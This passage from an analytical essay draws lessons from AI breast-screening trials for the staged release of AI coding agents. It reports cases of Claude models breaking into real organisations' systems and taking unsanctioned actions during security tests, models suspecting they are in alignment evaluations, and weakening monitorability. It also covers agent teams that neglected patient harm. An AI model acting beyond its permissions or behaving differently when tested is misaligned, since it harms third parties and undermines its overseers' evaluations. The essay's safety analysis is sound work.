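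Consensus and recall rates give some evidence against automation bias. If the tag had made radiologists pass examinations too readily, they should have flagged fewer. About 5% of tagged examinations went to a consensus discussion in both groups, and recalls were slightly higher in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000 compared with 10.8). This evidence is weak because the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most seem to have recalled more women in general. Some radiologists in the control group had also seen the tag before they switched viewers, so it had some influence on their readings too.

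Interval cancers probably won't show whether the tag causes radiologists to miss cancers. If they missed 16 because of it, perhaps eight would appear before the next screen. At the rate for low-scoring examinations in Norway, about 136 interval cancers would appear in this group anyway, and that number could vary by 12 in either direction by chance. It would be more informative to hide the tag on a random selection of examinations and compare how many cancers radiologists find with and without it.

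This question might never have come up in a conventional trial, because radiologists would have had to use the viewer specified in the protocol. Radiologists at any clinic that buys the software may switch between viewers in the same way, with nobody measuring the effects.

### Before and after in Stockholm

Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, which ran ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports a comparison of July 2018 to March 2019, when two radiologists read every mammogram, with July 2023 to March 2024. Recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5% of women, and cancer detection rose by 15%, from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000.

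The AI explains at most part of that rise. The two periods are five years apart, with a pandemic in between. In the hospital's trial, which used the same product at the same threshold, one radiologist plus AI found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Detection then rose from 4.7 to 5.5 with no change in how the hospital used the AI, so something else, or chance, must explain that part of the increase. With 93 cancers in the earlier period and 154 in the later one, the data are compatible with anything from an 11% fall to a 48% rise.

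The published figures are also inconsistent. AuntMinnie gives the same two detection rates but reports 93 cancers among 16,217 women and 154 among 26,629, or 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, which would mean detection barely changed. Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, describes a later presentation by Karin Dembrower, the hospital's head of breast radiology. By then the reported fall in recalls was 26% instead of 11%, and the rise in detection was 12.2%. Nicholls gives no counts or dates for the comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the new figures reflect a change in performance or in the calculation.

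*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports larger changes in Denmark. After AI-assisted reading was introduced, the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 22.6% to 33.6%, and the share of detected tumours that were 1 cm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. These numbers are encouraging, but they come from the same kind of comparison.

Routine use at Capio Sankt Göran can still provide a separate count of interval cancers for one radiologist plus AI, which the trial's paired design could not. AuntMinnie reported that Dembrower's team expected those results by June 2025, but Nicholls's January 2026 article reports none. A fair comparison would also need women screened over the same years at a similar hospital that uses two human readers.

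### A threshold can stop fitting

The number of women an AI flags can change even if nobody changes the software. Dembrower and colleagues set ScreenTrustCAD's threshold using 6,625 examinations from 2012 to 2015, all taken on the same make of machine as in the trial. They chose the score at which one radiologist plus AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The increase in the trial was larger, but the paper reports it as 4% in the results and 6% in the discussion, without explaining the difference. The counts support the 4%, with 261 cancers found by one radiologist plus AI and 250 by two radiologists.

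The researchers took this to mean that old mammograms may not be enough to set a threshold, and that programmes may have to adjust it repeatedly during use. The advice is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. A 2% gain would have meant five extra cancers instead of 11, and chance could easily explain that difference.

When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, its scores were distributed differently from those in their study of older mammograms, and they concluded that the threshold needed resetting. A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third. In PRAIM, Vara set the threshold to tag 60% of examinations as normal, but the AI tagged 56.7%, about 15,000 fewer examinations than planned.

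How much such a change matters depends on the AI's role. A second-reader AI whose scores drift upwards sends more healthy women's mammograms to discussion, and the radiologists will soon notice the extra work. If a rule-out AI's scores drift downwards, more cancers go unread, but the workload also falls, so staff are unlikely to report a problem.

A hospital can quickly detect a large shift in how often its AI flags women, because counting flags does not require waiting for a diagnosis. If a hospital screens 1,000 women a week and its AI normally flags 5.7% of them, as in ScreenTrustCAD, it should expect about 57 flags a week, give or take seven or eight. A jump to 80 would stand out within a week or two. At Capio Sankt Göran, the radiologist or the AI flagged 8.7% of examinations in routine use, close to the 8.9% in the trial, so there is no sign of a large shift there. But a stable number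 of flags does not show that the AI is still flagging the right women. Checking that requires diagnosed cancers, and a hospital screening 1,000 women a week finds about five a week.

### The software changes too

During PRAIM, Vara released ten updates to its product and replaced the underlying AI models three times. The 17.6% increase in detection is therefore an average over several versions and may not describe any one of them. For a programme that will get regular updates, this average may be more useful than a precise result for software that is no longer on sale.

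Trials usually test a version that the maker may soon replace. The newer version may be better, as it was in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, but it can still miss some cancers that the old one caught. Its scores may also be distributed differently, so the old threshold may no longer suit the system's role.

A programme can check an update by running both versions on the same stored mammograms and examining the cancers that only one of them flags. To be 95% confident that the new version loses fewer than 1% of the cancers the old one flagged, the programme would need about 300 of those cancers, and the new version would have to flag them all. A hospital that screens 50,000 women a year finds only about 250 cancers, so this check is better done on a national collection of images. Stored images can't show how radiologists will respond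 to changes in the marks, so the programme should also watch recalls and discussions closely after each update.

### Who checks, and who can stop it?

Vara, the company that makes the AI used in PRAIM, also did the checking. According to the description of PRAIM's public dataset, Vara collected the data under the monitoring plan that European device law requires of it. The company links its own records to the databases of the German screening programme and watches for shifts in the AI's scores, disagreements between the AI and radiologists, and missed cancers and false alarms by either.

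Vara is well placed to monitor its software because it can compare many sites, and few hospitals could build such a monitoring system themselves. But Vara also earns money from the software, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote the PRAIM paper. A screening programme that relies on the maker's monitoring should have its own access to the data, especially on interval cancers, because a single site has too few of them to analyse usefully.

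In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues wrote that no quality-assurance protocols existed for detecting and correcting this kind of drift, and called their absence a key barrier to using AI in health care. One aim of England's EDITH trial, according to its ISRCTN entry, is to develop a monitoring method for a national rollout.

It is less clear who may withdraw the AI from its role. In the presentation that Nicholls describes, Dembrower asked, "Who is responsible, who decides?", and the answer was that the radiologist leads and makes the decision. That covers whether to recall a particular woman, but not who should decide that the AI must stop reading for the whole hospital, or how bad the results would have to be.

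A 2025 brochure from Lunit, whose software the hospital uses, adds to the confusion. It describes the AI assessing every mammogram independently alongside one radiologist, but its small print states that physicians should use the product only after their own first reading, and that it does not replace a physician's complete review. If interval cancers rose, the hospital could argue that Lunit had promoted using the AI as an independent reader, and Lunit could cite the small print in response.

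Withdrawing the AI also requires staff. At Capio Sankt Göran, the change to AI ended evening and weekend work as well as the waiting list. Without the AI, the hospital would have to find a second human reader for tens of thousands of mammograms a year, and the waiting list could soon return. Going back becomes harder the longer a service runs with fewer readers, so the service needs to arrange to borrow readers before it has a reason to do so.

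### What programmes did in 2025 and 2026

In Germany, QuaMaDi, a scheme in which two radiologists independently read each mammogram, has let AI do the second reading since July 2025, according to the health insurer AOK (2025). Vara's *PRAIM* reports that the company's software is used in 40% of centres in the national screening programme, where it processes over 80,000 mammograms a month. DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte* quotes a German guideline that says AI has the potential to replace some human reading with results at least as good. The PRAIM study provides limited support for this, because two people read every mammogram in it.

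Ireland is at a much earlier stage. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the health service is "exploring" the technology because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. Radiographers take the X-rays, so software that reads them would not directly relieve that shortage.

England chose to run a randomised trial before deciding whether to adopt AI in breast screening. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the health service will invite nearly 700,000 women to take part in the trial, called EDITH. If the AI works, women screened without it in the meantime will miss its benefits. But EDITH will be able to compare women screened with AI to women screened during the same years whose mammograms two people read without it. A country that introduces AI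 everywhere at once can't make that comparison.

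## What follows for releasing more capable AI in stages?

England can wait for EDITH's results because two people still read each mammogram. Software companies have moved faster. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and that human developers review the code.

Coding agents do the most to raise this share. These are AI systems that take a task described in words, edit a program's files, run the program and propose a change. Before the company merges the change into the working program, another developer usually reads it, a step called code review. Code review is a lot like screening, because most changes are harmless and a serious fault that the reviewers miss may go unnoticed until the program fails or somebody breaks into it. As in screening, an AI can do several different jobs in code review, and each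 needs its own evidence.

### A ladder for a coding agent

The ladder below uses invented numbers for illustration. A company merges 10,000 changes a year, and two people review each one. Serious faults, such as an error that loses customers' data, occur in 200 changes. Each reviewer alone catches 100 of these faults, and together they catch 140, so 60 escape into the working program. These escaped faults correspond to interval cancers.

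| What the agent does | Claim | Comparator | Main endpoint | Invisible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on changes | Reviewers catch more serious faults when they see its comments | Two reviewers without comments | Escaped faults and reviewers' time | A fault with no comment, which a reassured reviewer passes |
| Replaces one of two reviewers | One person plus the agent lets no more faults through than two people | Two reviewers, including the way they settle disagreements | Escaped faults and time spent on disagreements | A fault that the agent and the remaining person both miss |
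| Chooses which changes people review | The changes it passes contain very few faults that people would have caught | Human review of those same changes | Faults that people find in a random sample of passed changes, then escaped faults | A serious fault in a change that looks trivial |
| Merges alone | Its merges do no more damage than merges that people have reviewed | The arrangement the company would otherwise use | Damage from escaped faults, and the time taken to notice and undo them | Harm that the automatic tests do not check for and the logs do not show |

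An agent that chooses which changes people review is doing the equivalent of rule-out, since nobody reads the rest. Before allowing that, a cautious company could try the equivalent of MASAI's triage, where one person still reads the changes the agent rates as low-risk.

Suppose the agent catches 130 of the 200 faults, 30 more than either person does. It could still be a poor replacement for a reviewer. If its 130 include all 100 that the remaining person catches, the pair catches only 130, 10 fewer than two people catch together. If its misses are independent of the person's, the pair catches 165. The agent's score is the same in both cases, so the company has to test it on faults that people miss.

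Shared misses are probably a greater danger in code than in screening. An AI that reads mammograms does not produce them, but the same model may write a code change, write the tests for it and then review it. If the model has misunderstood what the program should do, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and it may miss the error in review. An evaluation should therefore give separate results for changes that people wrote and changes that the model wrote.

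If the agent chooses which changes people review, it might pass 7,000 of the 10,000 without human review, including 10 of the 200 faults. Two reviewers would have caught about seven of those 10. The company saves 14,000 reviews a year but lets about seven more faults through, which may not be worthwhile if one of them exposes every customer's password.

Software has some advantages for running trials. A company can randomly assign code changes to different review arrangements, much as EDITH assigns clinic days. Many faults show up within weeks, and developers can often undo a bad change. They can also plant known faults in a test copy of the program and count how many the reviewers catch.

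A trial would still need about 71,000 changes in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a fifth in escaped faults, from 60 to 72 per 10,000 changes. The invented company would take 14 years to produce that many. Even a well-known project falls far short. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 7,524 merged changes to the public code for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. Only a very large company, or several that pooled their results, could run such a trial quickly.

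### How much people still do

If a company reported that people still had to steer or contribute to nine in ten of its code changes, that would be useful evidence about its agents' present role. But the figure would measure only how often people took part, and a safety argument depends on what would have happened if they hadn't. Developers could perhaps do less without much danger if they mostly told the agent which feature they wanted, but the same figure would be a strong reason to keep them if they were mostly stopping serious errors.

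Human review can also get weaker while the rules stay the same. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google Cloud, writes that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. That is about three working days' output for someone else to check. A reviewer who has to check it in an afternoon will probably read less closely, though the company can still truthfully say that a person reviewed every change.

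### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for how independently an agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. From least to most autonomous, the user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who only has to agree to certain actions, or an observer who can watch the agent and stop it. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a company can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

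That separation fits the screening evidence well, since the same software can be an added reader at one hospital and a second reader at another. But these levels are less precise than the screening roles. An agent that asks for approval might ask about every change or only about those it considers risky, and in the second case the approver never sees the risky changes that the agent mistook for safe ones.

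The level also leaves out how much damage the agent could do. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its setting. An agent that merges code on its own for a hobby website needs less evidence than one that only proposes changes to a hospital's prescribing system, where a tired approver could let a dangerous change through.

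### Safety cases

A safety case deals with this by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at something similar for the models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had released by that summer. It addressed misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It judged the risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low, though not negligible.

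Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its misalignment argument into eight numbered claims and treats use inside the company separately from use by customers. This makes it easier to see which claims would fail if the model's role changed. For example, the report lists reviews of code changes among its safeguards for internal use. If people do those reviews, letting Claude merge code without them would remove part of the argument's support, even if the model stayed the same.

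Anthropic asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, to review the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

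Evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is a reasonable basis for accepting that model now, but a poor one for accepting its successor, because it does not show that the safeguards would stop a stronger model. METR relied partly on limited capabilities when it reviewed the 2025 pilot, but by June 2026 those limits were harder to measure. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence to reach that view.

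Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It can also be hard to tell when a stage has ended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

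Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help competitors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. By comparison, EDITH's main endpoints and its limit on extra recalls are listed in a public registry.

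### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to overrule or stop the system, and to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

The rule was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices. Software development is not on the list, so a general coding agent would usually fall outside Article 14 unless a company used it as part of a system that is high-risk for another reason.

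Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In Kunar and Watson's experiments, even a strong warning did not reduce misses when tumours were rarer. A company could train its reviewers to recognise the bias and still not know how many faults they overlook. It would get much better evidence by planting faults that the agent is known to miss and counting how many the reviewers catch with and without its comments.

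Article 14 goes further for AI that identifies people remotely, such as from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is similar to double reading, and it helps only if the two people actually check separately.

### Does another checker make a team safer?

Companies could respond by adding more AI reviewers, which are cheap. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether that works. They asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to find at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No software could do both on the test data. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment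 for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis.

In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sensitivity of the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

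The researchers then added reviewers, who had to approve each piece of work before a coder could finish it. They tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also repeated each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level.

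Much of the problem seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a danger for someone else to deal with. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw it harming patients. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

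The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who had authority to change any part of the software. The remedies ranked similarly on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news recommendation, so a model's performance on one task was a poor predictor of its performance on the other.

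All the agents were Claude models, and the study did not test human reviewers. The result is still a serious problem for any safety argument that only counts checkers. In double reading, both radiologists look at the whole examination, whereas the coders and most of the reviewers in this experiment each had one part of a larger job. A company that replaces a human reviewer who understands the whole program with five agents that each check one file may reduce safety even though it adds reviews.

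### Where the comparison with screening breaks down

Breast screening checks every mammogram for cancer, so the only possible errors are a missed cancer and a false alarm. A general-purpose agent can do anything its access allows. If a company asks it to make a website faster, it might introduce a bug, delete a backup or send data to an outside service. Evaluators cannot list every such error in advance, so a single sensitivity figure for "unsafe actions" would depend mostly on which actions they had thought of.

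Screening programmes also eventually learn who had cancer. Some coding errors are discovered just as clearly, but a subtly wrong research result may stand for years, and an agent acting online may harm strangers who never learn what caused it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such harm can be to find, even for the developer. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

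That does not mean the risk is four in 481 million, because many of the transcripts came from settings where such a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British security test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. The rate of harm depends heavily on what the model is asked to do and what it can access, much as the cases an AI misses in screening depend on the threshold and on who reads them next.

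The worst harms may also be too rare for any sample to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one passed change in 100,000 is disastrous, a company would need to check 300,000 passed changes and find no disastrous ones, by the rule used earlier for auditing unread mammograms. At 7,000 passed changes a year, that would take more than 40 years. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but thousands of copies of the same model may make the same mistake on the same day. Unlike a missed cancer, which harms one woman, a bad change can reach every user of a program at once.

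The model would have been replaced long before then. Screening software changes too, as it did during PRAIM, but its task stays the same. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google's AI laboratory, calls the use of AI to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. A new general model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so a company can't assume that it will fail in the same places.

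A model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem with no real parallel in screening software. A mammogram AI gives an image the same score in a trial as in a clinic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the suspicion made it behave better, but a good result is much weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

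Radiologists also read differently when they know they are being tested, so screening researchers studied them at work. The same approach should help with coding agents. A company could have the agent silently judge real changes while people review them all, so that nothing marks the task as a test. The company would still be unsure how the agent would behave once it could merge changes, since a model can often see what permissions it has.

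### Are trials too slow?

MASAI took almost five years from enrolling its first participants to counting interval cancers. If an AI company waited that long, its results would be precise, but nobody would still be using the model it had tested. In the invented company, an agent whose misses are independent of the remaining reviewer's would cut escaped faults from 60 a year to 35, so each year of waiting would also let 25 more faults escape.

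This is a good argument against copying MASAI's timetable, but it doesn't justify skipping the comparison. A company could permanently keep a small random share of changes under its old review arrangement. Each new model would have an up-to-date comparison, and the company would be testing how it uses agents across many versions, as PRAIM did with Vara's updates. A large company might learn enough within weeks about frequent faults that developers can undo. AI developers can also slow down when they think they have to. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

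The objection is irrelevant to rare disasters, because even a fast trial could not measure them. Limiting what the agent can reach protects against them better. An agent might merge changes to page-layout code on its own but have no access to payment records or to the controls of its own monitoring. These limits reduce the damage if the agent is unsafe. They don't show that it is safe, but they allow a trial to collect evidence about the errors it can count.

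### When one stage is taken as proof of the next

A good record at one stage does not by itself justify moving to the next. Suppose the invented company replaces one of its two reviewers with the agent, and escaped faults fall from 60 to 35. That result reflects the work of the agent and the remaining reviewer together, but the managers conclude that the agent is better than their staff and let it merge alone. The agent still catches 130 of the 200 faults, so 70 now escape, twice as many as when it worked with a person and more than when two people did the reviewing.

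ScreenTrustCAD's "AI alone" result depended on radiologists' discussions, and MASAI's result depended on a person reading every mammogram. Releasing an AI agent in stages creates the same problem, because each stage removes some of the people whose work showed how the agent was doing. A company therefore has to collect the evidence for each stage before starting it, while people still review everything, and keep checking a random sample afterwards.

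A staged release also has to be reversible. The developer has to decide beforehand which results would take authority away from the agent and who makes that decision, and keep enough reviewers in practice to take over. Such commitments are hard to keep under commercial pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objects that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company does need some flexibility when its tests go out of date within months, but outsiders then have no fixed result to hold it to if it keeps moving to the next stage on weak evidence.
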